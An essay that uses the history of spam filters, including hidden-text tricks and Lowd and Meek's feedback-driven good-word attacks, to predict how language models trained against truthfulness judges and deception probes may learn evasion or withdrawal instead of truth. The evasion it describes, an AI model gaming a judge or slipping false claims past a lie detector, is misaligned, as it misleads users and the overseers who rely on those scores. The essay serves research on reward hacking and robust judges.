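# What the history of spam filtering predicts about training language models against learned truthfulness judges

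## Spam filters and truthfulness judges as learned classifiers

A spam filter separates unwanted bulk email from the mail a person wants. Early filters relied mostly on hand-written rules. In the late 1990s, programmers began replacing these rules with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which features of a text go with each label. A truthfulness judge is also a learned classifier. It takes a text, usually one written by a language model, and scores how truthful it is. Developers use these scores to compare models, and can also use them to train a model by rewarding it when its text scores well.

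A language model trained to pass a learned truthfulness judge (the generator) may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn only to write what the judge accepts. Spam filtering is relevant because spammers have been writing text to get past learned classifiers for more than twenty years. The survey *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) includes this contest in its definitions, where spam succeeds by getting past filters and filters succeed by stopping it.

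The parallel is limited because a spammer has a payload to deliver, such as a sales pitch or a link, and a message that drops the payload to get past the filter has failed. A generator has no such payload, so it can replace a false claim with a true one if the true one scores better, unless some other part of the reward favours the falsehood.

### How a statistical spam filter works

The simplest learned filter treats a message as a "bag of words", recording which words occur and ignoring their order. Training consists of counting. In an example from Cormack, the word "money" occurs in 100 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones, so the odds that a message containing it is spam are 20 to 1, a probability of 0.952. If the training set holds 1,000 messages of each kind, 900 spam and 995 legitimate messages lack the word. Its absence therefore gives odds of about 0.9 to 1, which is very weak evidence,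 and many filters ignore absent words.

A message contains many words, and the filter has to combine them. The method known as naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. Under that assumption the evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds(spam, given the message) = log-odds(spam) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The first term on the right is the base rate, the logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the training set. Each weight w is the log-odds for a message containing that word, minus the base rate. With equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, the base rate is zero and "money" gets a weight of about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If "agenda" has the opposite counts, 5 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, its weight is −3.0, and a message with both words has even odds of being spam. Words that carry the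 offer and words that pad it out are added in the same way. Words typical of legitimate mail lower the score as much as spam words raise it, a symmetry that Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, counted among the method's strengths.

The independence assumption is false. "Sildenafil" appears far more often in messages that also mention "Viagra", so the filter counts much the same evidence twice and its probabilities are wrong. It still often classifies messages correctly, and *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* describes the method as very popular in commercial and open-source filters. Logistic regression, another common method, also uses a weighted sum but fits all the weights jointly, which divides the weight for shared evidence among words that tend to appear together. Both methods produce linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of a message's features and label the message spam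 if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The right threshold for a spam filter depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Lowering the threshold catches a larger share of spam (the true positive rate) but also wrongly flags a larger share of legitimate mail (the false positive rate). In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues derived the threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block a message only when its probability of being spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). They tried three values of λ on 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list, using the number of word features that worked best for each value.

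| Cost ratio λ | Threshold | Share of spam caught | Share of spam among blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 78.4% | 99.5% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 63.1% | 100% |

The filter blocked about two legitimate messages at each of the lower thresholds and none at the highest. Avoiding those two errors meant letting through another 75 to 95 spam messages. But with λ at 999, one blocked legitimate message was enough to make the filter worse than no filter, and only one of the feature counts that Androutsopoulos and colleagues tried avoided such an error. They concluded that the filter was not safe to use where blocked mail is deleted.

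Researchers use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, to compare filters without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random spam message gets a higher score than a random legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cormack put the AUC of typical spam filters at 0.999 or higher. Truthfulness judges often have a much lower AUC.

A figure like 0.999 describes only the mail used to test the filter. The learning method assumes that the training messages are a random sample of future messages, but they cannot be, because the future messages do not exist yet and their senders may write them with the filter in mind. The label also depends on something outside the text. As Androutsopoulos and colleagues observed, a message is spam because somebody mailed it blindly to a great many people, whatever its words. The filter works because spam happens to have a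 distinctive vocabulary. Truth is similar in that whether a sentence is true depends on the world, so a classifier that is given only the sentence must rely on whatever features tend to accompany truth.

### How a generator learns from a score

Training against a judge is a loop, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in detail. The generator samples answers to a prompt. A learned model, called the reward model, scores each answer, and the scores serve as the training signal. An optimizer then adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeats with the updated generator, often for thousands of rounds or more.

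GRPO, a widely used algorithm, treats a score as high or low relative to the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5. The simplest version of the algorithm then reinforces the first answer with a weight of 0.4, leaves the second alone, and discourages the other two with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The judge contributes nothing else to the update, so if the first answer scored 0.9 because of its sober tone, the update still reinforces everything in it, including any false claim.

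*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rewards. The true reward is what developers want but cannot compute, in this case truthfulness. The proxy reward is one they can compute, which is the output of a trained reward model, a fixed rule, or a language model prompted to act as a grader. Optimizing the proxy improves the true reward only while the proxy stays accurate on the texts the generator writes as it changes. Spam filters have a similar sampling problem, but with a truthfulness judge, training the generator itself moves its texts away from those the judge learned from.

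The usual brake is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model's distribution of outputs. The optimizer maximizes

score − β × KL(generator ‖ starting model)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the brake. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that goes with the textbook, derives what the ideal solution looks like: take each answer's probability under the starting model, multiply it by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

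The ideal solution depends strongly on β, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the starting model writes one evasive answer for every thousand honest ones, and the judge scores the evasive answer 0.5 higher. At β = 0.5, the ideal solution has fewer than three evasive answers per thousand honest ones. At β = 0.1 it has about 148, and at β = 0.05 the evasive answers outnumber the honest ones by 22 to one. An answer that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

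Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert lists recent recipes without one, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and links the change to the rise of verifiable rewards, which depend on something a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. These rewards are much less prone to overoptimization, which is training so far that the score rises while true quality falls. A learned truthfulness judge offers no such protection, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is risky when a reward model or a language model does the grading.

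The loop described so far is on-policy, meaning that the generator learns from texts it writes during training. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of texts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common off-policy method, developers prepare pairs of answers in advance and mark the better one in each pair, and the optimizer raises its probability relative to the other. A judge may have helped choose the better answers, but it never evaluates new text from the generator. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) treats this difference in exploration as central. An on-policy generator is like a spammer who can test any number of drafts against the filter and keep the ones that pass, while off-policy training is more like studying an archive of old messages labeled with the filter's verdicts.

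### Three kinds of truthfulness judge

The truthfulness judge most similar to a spam filter is a classifier whose only input is the text. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tests how much style alone reveals about whether an answer is true, using a deliberately crude classifier. The main test used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. The classifier had no access to the questions. It used six numbers that describe an answer's negation, hedging, length and word choice, and it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Without the count of negating words, accuracy fell to 62.5%, probably because the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. On another benchmark, HaluEval QA, where the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, the same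 six features reached an AUC of 0.973.

A judge that learns from such data may treat "not" as a sign of truth, just as a spam filter treats "agenda" as a sign of legitimate mail. A large language model in the same role can also check a claim against the many facts it absorbed in training, but it cannot look anything up. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) consider even the best language models unreliable judges of long answers, because the judge can hallucinate too.

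A claim-checking pipeline checks an answer against outside evidence. In VeriScore, the pipeline that Chen and colleagues use, a language model splits an answer into separate claims, a web search gathers evidence on them, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each one. The resulting score, called factual precision, is the share of an answer's claims that the checker finds supported. Such a judge can detect a fluent false claim even when nothing in its style suggests it is false, provided the search finds the right page. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for a training loop, so Chen and colleagues had to reduce the time to under five seconds.

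Factual precision does not measure how complete an answer is, so one supported claim scores as well as fifty. It also does not measure relevance. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. The model called him an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Those facts are filler claims, which are supported claims that do not address the question.

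A probe takes as input the writer model's activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute as they process a text. The detector in Cundy and Gleave is a logistic regression on the activations of a middle layer at the last token, or word fragment, of the answer. Like the spam filter, it applies a threshold to a weighted sum, but it uses different features. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of their data and typically set the threshold for a false positive rate between 0.01% and 10%.

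Probes that read a model's activations are attractive because activations may contain information that the text lacks, such as a sign that the model represents its own statement as false. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. But if the model has learned a common error as fact, its activations contain no conflict for a probe to detect. The detector in Cundy and Gleave also relied partly on syntax, and adversarial phrasing could fool it.

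### False statements and deceptive statements

A statement is false if the facts contradict it, and deceptive if it leads the reader to a false belief that the writer has the information to correct. When a model repeats a textbook error, its output is false but not deceptive in this sense. A text can still be deceptive if it contains no false sentences.

Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the earlier context of the conversation directly contradicts it. In one of their examples, an assistant has a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. This definition keeps the labels clean but leaves out misleading emphasis, omission and arrangement.

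*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) examines summaries that mislead by rearranging true events. The researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a language model split each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a continuous story in the new order. Every event in the new story occurs in the source, but the order implies the wrong causes. In an illustration of the method, a man's violence precedes a break-up and the woman's outing with somebody else. When the outing is put first, she seems to have provoked him. FactScore, which checks claims one by one against the source, separated the accurate summaries from the rearranged ones with an average AUC of 50.45%, about what guessing would achieve. The best judge in the comparison, a language model that compared the whole summary with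 the source, reached only 64.23%.

A judge's target therefore depends on its labels and inputs. The pipeline checks for unsupported claims. A text classifier learns the distinction its labels record, usually true versus false. A probe may learn to separate true from false statements or honest from deceptive answers, depending on which contrast its training examples contain. A generator can still mislead people when its output passes a judge of falsehood, or be wrong when it passes a judge of deception.

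### Truth, evasion and withdrawal

Training can raise a generator's score on a given answer in three ways. The generator may replace a false or misleading answer with a true one. It may find a version that scores better but is as false or misleading as before, which is evasion. Or it may give less information, hedge or decline to answer, which is withdrawal.

Suppose the question is whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and the judge is a text-only classifier that has learned to favour negation. All the answers below are invented.

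| Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | Yes. Cracking your knuckles wears out the joints and causes arthritis. |
| Truth | No. Studies have not found more arthritis in people who crack their knuckles. |
| Evasion | Not at once, and not in every joint, but there is no avoiding it: cracked knuckles end in arthritis. |
| Withdrawal | Not everyone agrees about this, and a doctor can tell you more about your own joints. |

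A generator would evade each judge differently. Against a claim-checking pipeline, it could keep the original answer, with its two false claims, and append eighteen accurate ones about the anatomy of the hand, which would raise factual precision from 0 to 0.9. Against a probe, it would have to produce a false answer whose activations stay below the threshold.

Withdrawal is harder to assess because declining to answer is the right response when the generator lacks the information. It needs its own category because the reader gets neither a falsehood nor an answer. Real cases can mix the categories, as in the reply about Leon Wildes, which leaves the question unanswered and makes filler claims instead.

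The score rises in all these cases, so an experimenter who records only the score cannot tell them apart. Detecting evasion requires a check on truth that was not used in training, such as human labels or a different kind of judge. To detect withdrawal, the experimenter must measure how much information the answers still give about the question.

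## How spammers responded to filters that learn

Spammers had got past every earlier defence by 2002, when the programmer Graham popularized statistical filtering. He compared those defences to pesticides that breed resistant insects, but thought a filter that reads the text would be different. Spammers can forge a return address or send from another server, but they have to deliver their message. Graham argued that they would have no way round software that could recognize it.

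Graham relied on two properties of the filter. It keeps learning, so a new disguise works only until users have marked enough examples as spam. It also learns separately for each user. His mail often mentioned Lisp, a programming language, so the word worked almost like a password for reaching him. A spammer could not know the equivalent words for millions of strangers.

The rest of Graham's argument was economic. Graham put the response to spam at 15 per million messages at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, so spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), Graham calculated that blocking 95% of spam would divide spammers' revenue by 20, and blocking 99.5% would divide it by 200. One spammer charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. Graham reckoned that if responses fell a hundredfold, the mailing would be worth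 $220. Margins at the time make this plausible. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) describes a 2002 mailing that cost $350 and brought in $1,500 from a response rate of 0.0023%. At that cost, a filter that stopped 77% of the messages would have removed the profit.

A spammer could still avoid incriminating words. Graham predicted that the "spam of the future" would be a line of neutral text followed by a link, and expected few people to click on it. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he wrote that forcing spammers into neutral language might be enough to ruin most of them. The blogger Jeremy Bowers had already doubted this in a 2002 exchange on Cadenhead's weblog. Fewer than one recipient in a thousand answered spam to begin with, and Bowers did not expect those people to stop.

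Graham thought links might decide the contest between spammers and filters, because about 95% of his spam contained a web address, which he considered the hardest part for a spammer to change. A filter could visit the advertised site and classify its text, or check a shared list of sites that other users had reported.

### Disguised words and hidden text

Spammers first responded by disguising their messages. In January 2003, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free learning filter POPFile, presented a catalogue of these disguises, *The Spammer's Compendium*. The table gives its main entries.

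| Disguise | What the filter received | What the recipient saw |
|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters | "M0RTG4GE" | A misspelled but readable word |
| Spaced letters | "M O R T G A G E" | A readable word |
| HTML comment inside a word | "milli", a comment, "onaire" | "millionaire" |
| White text on a white background | The pitch and a string of rare words | The pitch |
| News story inside a false HTML tag | The pitch and the story | The pitch |
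| Text cut into table columns | Fragments of words | Ordinary lines of text |
| Image in place of text | Image tags and web addresses | A picture of the pitch |
| JavaScript program | Encoded text | The pitch, once the message opened |

Most of these tricks exploit a difference between the code a filter processes and the page a mail program displays. Filters can counter them by making their input resemble what the recipient sees. POPFile deleted HTML comments, rejoined letters separated by spaces, and compared the colour of the text with that of its background. It did not yet have a good solution for JavaScript.

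Many disguises also failed because they were distinctive. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848, or odds of about 65 to 1, and "V1agra" a probability of 0.9998, or odds of about 5,000 to 1. The gap was unusually wide because Graham corresponded about spam, so some of his legitimate mail contained the correct spelling. In general, though, a disguised word is stronger evidence of spam than the original, because honest senders have no reason to disguise it. Messages sent as images had a similar weakness, since they needed image tags and a web address, both strong signs of spam.

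Adding random dictionary words did little to help spam get past the filter. Most of the words had never appeared in the user's mail, so they counted as roughly neutral, and Graham's filter used only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 0.5. Random sender names made spam easier to detect, because names like Krystal and Louella never appeared among the many strangers who sent Graham legitimate mail.

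Graham reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam in August 2003. That figure comes from one programmer with an unusual vocabulary who maintained his filter carefully. Larger collections give a better picture of what spammers were doing. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos gathered between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained at least one trick. Over the ten months, spammers used HTML comments to split words less often, invisible text remained popular, and the share of messages with no tricks rose. Graham-Cumming concluded that some spammers had realized their tricks made spam easier to spot.

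Microsoft's Geoff Hulten compared two samples of spam sent to the company's Hotmail webmail service about a year apart. According to an attendee's conference notes on an Apache wiki (2004), the average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. In the 2004 sample, a fifth of messages disguised words and a tenth included links to respectable sites, a trick absent from the earlier sample. These findings are compatible with Sophos's if some spammers were adding tricks while others were dropping them altogether. This is a guess, because neither dataset tracks individual senders.

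In *full o' spaces*, a thread on the mailing list for the SpamBayes filter, a contributor observed that spammers keep a trick only if it gets past filters and still draws an acceptable response. This explains why spammers don't keep sending messages that neither filters nor people can read. It also explains why they still use hidden text, which filters can read but recipients cannot see, since it changes the filter's input and leaves the sales pitch readable. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) treats hidden text as a current threat, more than twenty years after Graham-Cumming catalogued it.

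### Neutral messages and borrowed prose

The short messages with links that Graham had forecast arrived within a year. By August 2003 he was seeing them regularly, and they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed. He found this encouraging because spammers had moved the sales pitch to a website, and every extra click loses customers.

Another user had less success catching it. In December 2003, Malayter (2003) told the SpamBayes list in *More "spam of the future" lately?* that messages made of nonsensical English sentences and a link were passing his trained filter with spam scores of 10% or less. He had trained the filter on each one, but the link's domain changed every time. This is one user's complaint over a few days, but it describes a case where the training examples had no stable feature for the filter to learn.

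Some spammers took their neutral text from books. In his history *Spam*, Brunton (2013) calls the result "litspam". A 45-word example from one of his own accounts combined fragments of at least four works, including Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World* and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*. Literature had an advantage over a dictionary because its words are in common use, so they are more likely to have appeared in legitimate mail and to have weights that lower the spam score.

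Brunton attributes two purposes to litspam. The first was to offset the incriminating words in a message. He interprets the many messages that contained only gibberish, without even a link, as tests of what got through. The second was to damage the filter. A user who marked litspam as spam taught the filter to treat words like "laughed" and "stillness" as signs of spam, which would eventually make it block legitimate mail. He infers both purposes from the messages and from how filters work, and gives no testimony from the spammers.

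Graham thought borrowed prose was ineffective because a passage from a novel does not resemble any particular person's mail. His argument is strongest for the individually trained filter he recommended. Many people instead used a filter that their employer or mail provider ran for everyone, and a spammer could test messages against a shared filter by opening an account. Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003) reported that spammers were acquiring anti-spam tools and adjusting their messages to them. Brunton quotes researchers who found that, a few years later, the operators of Storm, a network of infected computers, used test accounts to check that new message templates got past filters. Controlled experiments on good-word attacks have since measured how much such access to a filter helps.

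### From sales to fraud

Brunton argues more broadly that learning filters changed what spammers did for a living. Stock sales phrases became a liability because filters had learned them. Fewer messages got through, so a few dollars' profit on a bottle of pills no longer supported the business. Spammers also had to write more inventively and send many more messages to reach the same number of inboxes.

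On this account, filters favoured spammers who could earn more from each success or send mail more cheaply. Phishers, who posed as a bank or another trusted body to obtain passwords, could make thousands of dollars from one victim. Other messages installed malicious software that added the infected computers to botnets, networks that a criminal controls remotely. Those computers then sent more spam at their owners' expense.

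Marketers who tried to stay within the law fared worst. The US CAN-SPAM Act, in force from January 2004, regulated commercial email, and senders who wanted to appear compliant added disclaimers and unsubscribe links. Filters could easily recognize this standard wording. Brunton concludes that the law and filtering together eliminated the would-be legitimate marketers and left spamming to criminals.

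Counts of spam by subject only partly support this. In Hulten's samples, spam for products such as Viagra doubled from 17% to 34% of the total between 2003 and 2004, as learning filters were spreading. ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2004), using figures from the filtering company Brightmail, reported that scams made up 7% of spam in April 2004 and fraud another 5%. Radicati Group's *An Analyst Review of Hotmail Anti-Spam Technology* (2010) put phishing at 11% of spam in 2009 and email fraud at 7%, while commercial advertising still accounted for 67% and illicit advertising for another 12%.

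The rise from 12% to 18% may mean little, because the two firms used different categories and different mail. But spammers were plainly still sending sales pitches. Brunton could still be right about who sent them, since counting messages by subject does not show whether an advertisement for pills came from a lawful marketer or a criminal with a botnet. Such a count also gives a phishing message and a pill advertisement equal weight, no matter how much more the phishing message earns.

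Storm depended on cheap sending. Researchers who infiltrated the botnet followed almost 350 million messages over 26 days. Their paper, which Schneier quotes in *The Economics of Spam*, reports that these led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88 in total. At the price Graham's spammer charged in 2002, a mailing of that size would have cost about $30,800. Graham was therefore right that returns could fall below what sending had cost, but he had not allowed for the cost falling too. Storm's operators did not pay for the computers or their connections. Graham had also assumed that spammers were already sending as much as they could, but each Storm computer sent an average of 152 messages a minute.

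Content filters were only partly responsible for the low returns. By Brunton's figures, only about one Storm message in six was delivered, and that was before most of the filtering. Blacklists, like content filters, also gave spammers a reason to build botnets. Mail providers used them to record the internet addresses that spam came from, regardless of what the messages said. Lecture notes in MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam* list large botnets among the ways around blacklists, because they give a spammer access to a great many addresses.

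Online crime was also growing for reasons unrelated to filters. Moore, Clayton and Anderson, three security researchers, date its rise as a serious industry to about 2004. In the same period, according to Pew Research Center's *SPIM, SPAM, SPUM*, Congress passed CAN-SPAM, several prominent spammers faced legal action, and companies and governments began coordinated efforts against spam. Timing alone therefore cannot isolate the effect of filters. Brunton's account gives a credible reason why filters would favour criminals, and Storm's testing of templates shows that spammers took filters into account. How much of the shift would have happened without learning filters is unknown.

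### How Graham's predictions turned out

Graham's central claim, that software could recognize the message, has held up well for the recipient. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes detection at the large mail providers as nearly perfect, but the providers do not rely on text alone, and Ferrara credits regulation as well as technology for the progress. Graham's stronger claim, that spammers would have no way around such a filter, was too optimistic. Malayter's messages got through because they contained almost nothing recognizable.

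Graham was right about the form spam would take and half right about links. Spammers needed a link, but they could vary it. He had expected that they would need a new domain each time, and changing the domain in every message proved practical. Links to respectable sites also gave filters misleading evidence. His proposal to examine the linked site was sounder than his belief that the link would be hard to change.

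Neutral language did not put spammers out of business. Graham was thinking of advertisements, which are less appealing without capital letters and exclamation marks, but a phishing message is more persuasive when it looks like ordinary mail. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University that Ferrara describes, 16% of recipients gave up their credentials to a phishing email from an unknown sender, and 72% did when it seemed to come from a friend. Changes that help a phishing message get past a filter can also help it deceive the reader. Graham had noticed a milder case in 2002, when some advertisements for a dating service, written as personal notes from a woman, were statistically indistinguishable from real mail.

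Graham also thought spammers would find it hard to reword their pitches. Software could insert random words or misspell existing ones, but rewriting a pitch in less suspicious language "would take AI", and he expected most spammers to lack the skill to do it themselves. A truthfulness judge does not have this protection, because the language model being trained against it produces new wordings at every step.

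He forecast that there would be less spam, but spammers sent more. The research firm Radicati counted 37.7 billion spam messages a day in 2004, or 49% of all email, according to *Redmond Channel Partner*'s "Spam Trends" (2005). Brightmail's figure for April 2004 was 64%, so such estimates are rough. But the share clearly rose, since Brunton puts it at about 85% by the end of 2006, measured before the providers' own filters. Botnets later sent around 120 billion messages a day. Graham-Cumming, quoted by Boing Boing in 2003, had predicted that volume would increase as spammers sent variants of their messages to get them through.

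Spam also continued to make money. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Those revenues are small for an industry of that reach, which fits Graham's view that filters could deprive it of income. But they were enough to keep it going when sending was nearly free.

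Graham was most accurate about the senders. He predicted that the remaining spammers would be "real outlaws", and that mailers who claimed their recipients had opted in would have to quit or start concealing themselves. Brunton describes the same outcome, but draws on Graham's essays for the explanation as well as the prediction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

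### Spammers who quit or became legitimate

A generator can respond to a truthfulness judge by telling the truth. The equivalent for a spammer would be to send mail that people had asked for. Graham suggested something close to this in 2003, when he remarked that rewriting a mortgage pitch without words like "lenders" and "refinance" would be more work than moving to a more legitimate business, but he gave no example of a spammer who had moved. Brunton says the semi-legitimate marketers either left the business or became criminals, and he names none who went on to send wanted mail.

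One small piece of evidence points the other way. Graham once received spam promoting Omaha Steaks with "F.R.E.E._Hamburgers" in the subject line, so at least one sender advertising an ordinary, lawful product disguised words the way spammers with more to hide did. A single message cannot establish a trend, and this one does not show who sent it.

The lack of known conversions to legitimate mailing is weak evidence that none occurred. Prosecuted spammers, such as Sanford Wallace and Alan Ralsky, left court records, but someone who gave up because the money ran out had no reason to announce it. The large datasets cannot show conversions either, because they contain only messages already identified as spam and do not track who sent them. A spammer who had retired and one who now wrote only to willing subscribers would both be missing from Sophos's 28 million messages.

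## Experiments with good-word attacks

A good-word attack leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate email. For example, a small linear filter like the one described earlier gives each word a log-odds weight, and the base rate adds zero to the total. The filter blocks a message if its probability of being spam exceeds 0.9, which corresponds to a total above 2.2. The weights in this example are invented.

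| Word in the message | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| refinance | +2.6 | 2.6 |
| mortgage | +2.1 | 4.7 |
| lowest | +1.0 | 5.7 |
| rate | +0.6 | 6.3 |
| agenda (added) | −3.0 | 3.3 |
| attached (added) | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Thursday (added) | −0.7 | 1.8 |

The pitch alone totals 6.3, a spam probability of 99.8%. The three added words lower the total to 1.8, or 86%, and the message passes the filter. The offer itself is unchanged, and the spammer can put the extra words below it or hide them in white text.

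To get through the filter, the spammer had to lower the total by 4.1. Three words were enough because one of them, "agenda", has a very large weight. A spammer who could find only words worth −0.1 each would need about 40. The number of words needed therefore depends on how much the spammer knows about the weights, and researchers have measured it at different levels of knowledge.

### Attacks with and without feedback

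Lowd and Meek (2005) report the fullest of the early measurements in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression (which they call maximum entropy), on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested both on 10,000 later messages to other users. They set each filter's threshold for a false positive rate of 10%, though volunteers' labelling mistakes account for part of that rate. At that setting, logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

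Lowd and Meek then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights add up to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words each attack needed. For attacks that used a collection of ordinary English, it shows the result for the best collection.

| How the attacker chose words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Test messages sent |
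|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Backfired | Backfired | None |
| Most common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 | None |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. By 2004 most email was spam and much of that spam already contained random words, so a random word was more likely to count against a message than for it. Yet Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) still describes random dictionary words as the most common attack on this type of filter, which suggests that many spammers had little idea which messages were getting through.

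The best attack without feedback chose the words that were most frequent in ordinary English relative to a public archive of spam. Lowd and Meek tried four sources of ordinary English. With Reuters news articles, an attacker would have needed 112 words to beat naive Bayes and 735 to beat logistic regression. With messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the attacker would have needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression. A spammer without feedback could not have known which source to use, so 112 and 149 are best cases. Both figures are also extrapolated from typical word weights rather than measured from messages that passed the filters.

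An attacker who can see whether test messages get through can find good words without guessing. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and a spam message that it blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time, sending each version to an account behind the filter until one is blocked. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both probably lie close to the filter's threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words to the blocked version, one per test message. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. Finding 100 good words took fewer than 5,000 test messages on average, and more than 60% of the time it took fewer than 1,000.

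A longer procedure finds the strongest good words. The attacker adds a spam word to the borderline message and checks which good words still get it past the filter. Repeating this with different spam words sorts the good words by strength.

When the attacker could send test messages and learn only whether the filter blocked each one, the list of good words shrank from 112 to 29 for naive Bayes and from 149 to 9 for logistic regression. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

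A generator in training gets richer feedback than a spammer, because the judge already scores every answer as part of training. A hypothetical run of 1,000 rounds with 64 answers in each would produce 64,000 scores, about as many as the number of test messages in the largest attack. The comparison is loose because Lowd and Meek chose each test message to locate the filter's threshold, whereas the optimizer only reinforces answers that happen to score well. Still, the number of trials that made the attack burdensome for a spammer is ordinary for a training run.

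### The more accurate filter was easier to exploit

Logistic regression filtered unaltered mail better than naive Bayes but did much worse against an attacker who got feedback from the filter. Even the quicker search, which stops at the first good words it finds, did more damage to logistic regression than the slower search did to naive Bayes.

The reason is that the two methods distribute their weights differently. Logistic regression sets weights to separate the training messages as well as possible, and in doing so gave some features a very large influence. Its most negative weight was −0.63 on the rescaled measure, so a single feature could move the median blocked message almost two-thirds of the way to the threshold. The most negative weight in naive Bayes was −0.13.

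Without feedback, the order was roughly reversed. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat, because its weights come from much the same comparison of word frequencies that the attacker was making. Fewer than 300 words from any of the four sources were enough. The strongest words in logistic regression were harder to guess, but this protected the filter only until an attacker could test words against it.

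Lowd and Meek also trained logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60 to 100% more words, but this filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes, and they expected even smaller weights to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. When they briefly tried a lower false positive rate of 5%, to block less legitimate mail, the filters became easier to attack, as one would expect, because a higher threshold leaves a smaller margin for the good words to overcome.

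These experiments show that the classifier that does better on unaltered text can do worse against someone searching for its weaknesses. Developers who choose a truthfulness judge by its accuracy on a fixed benchmark also risk picking the one that does worse under attack. The experiments covered only two filters and one collection of mail, so they don't establish that accurate classifiers are fragile in general.

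### Retraining on attacked messages

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. Looking for lists of unrelated words would not work for long, because a spammer could search the web for paragraphs rich in the right words or have a language model write sentences around them. If the filter made random errors in its responses, an attacker could send more test messages and average the results. They found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter on spam with good words added.

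They divided their test messages into two sets of 5,000, one for retraining and one for testing. To attack a spam message, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words, one at a time, until it passed the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. They duplicated the attacked messages in the training data because 5,000 new examples would otherwise have had little effect alongside 500,000 old ones.

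Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% with the first good words found and by 87% with the best ones. For logistic regression, both reductions were more than 99%. After retraining, only one of the four combinations of filter and word list still showed a loss, of 0.15%. In the other three, the retrained filter blocked slightly more spam with added good words than the original filter had blocked before any attack. Logistic regression now did as well as naive Bayes.

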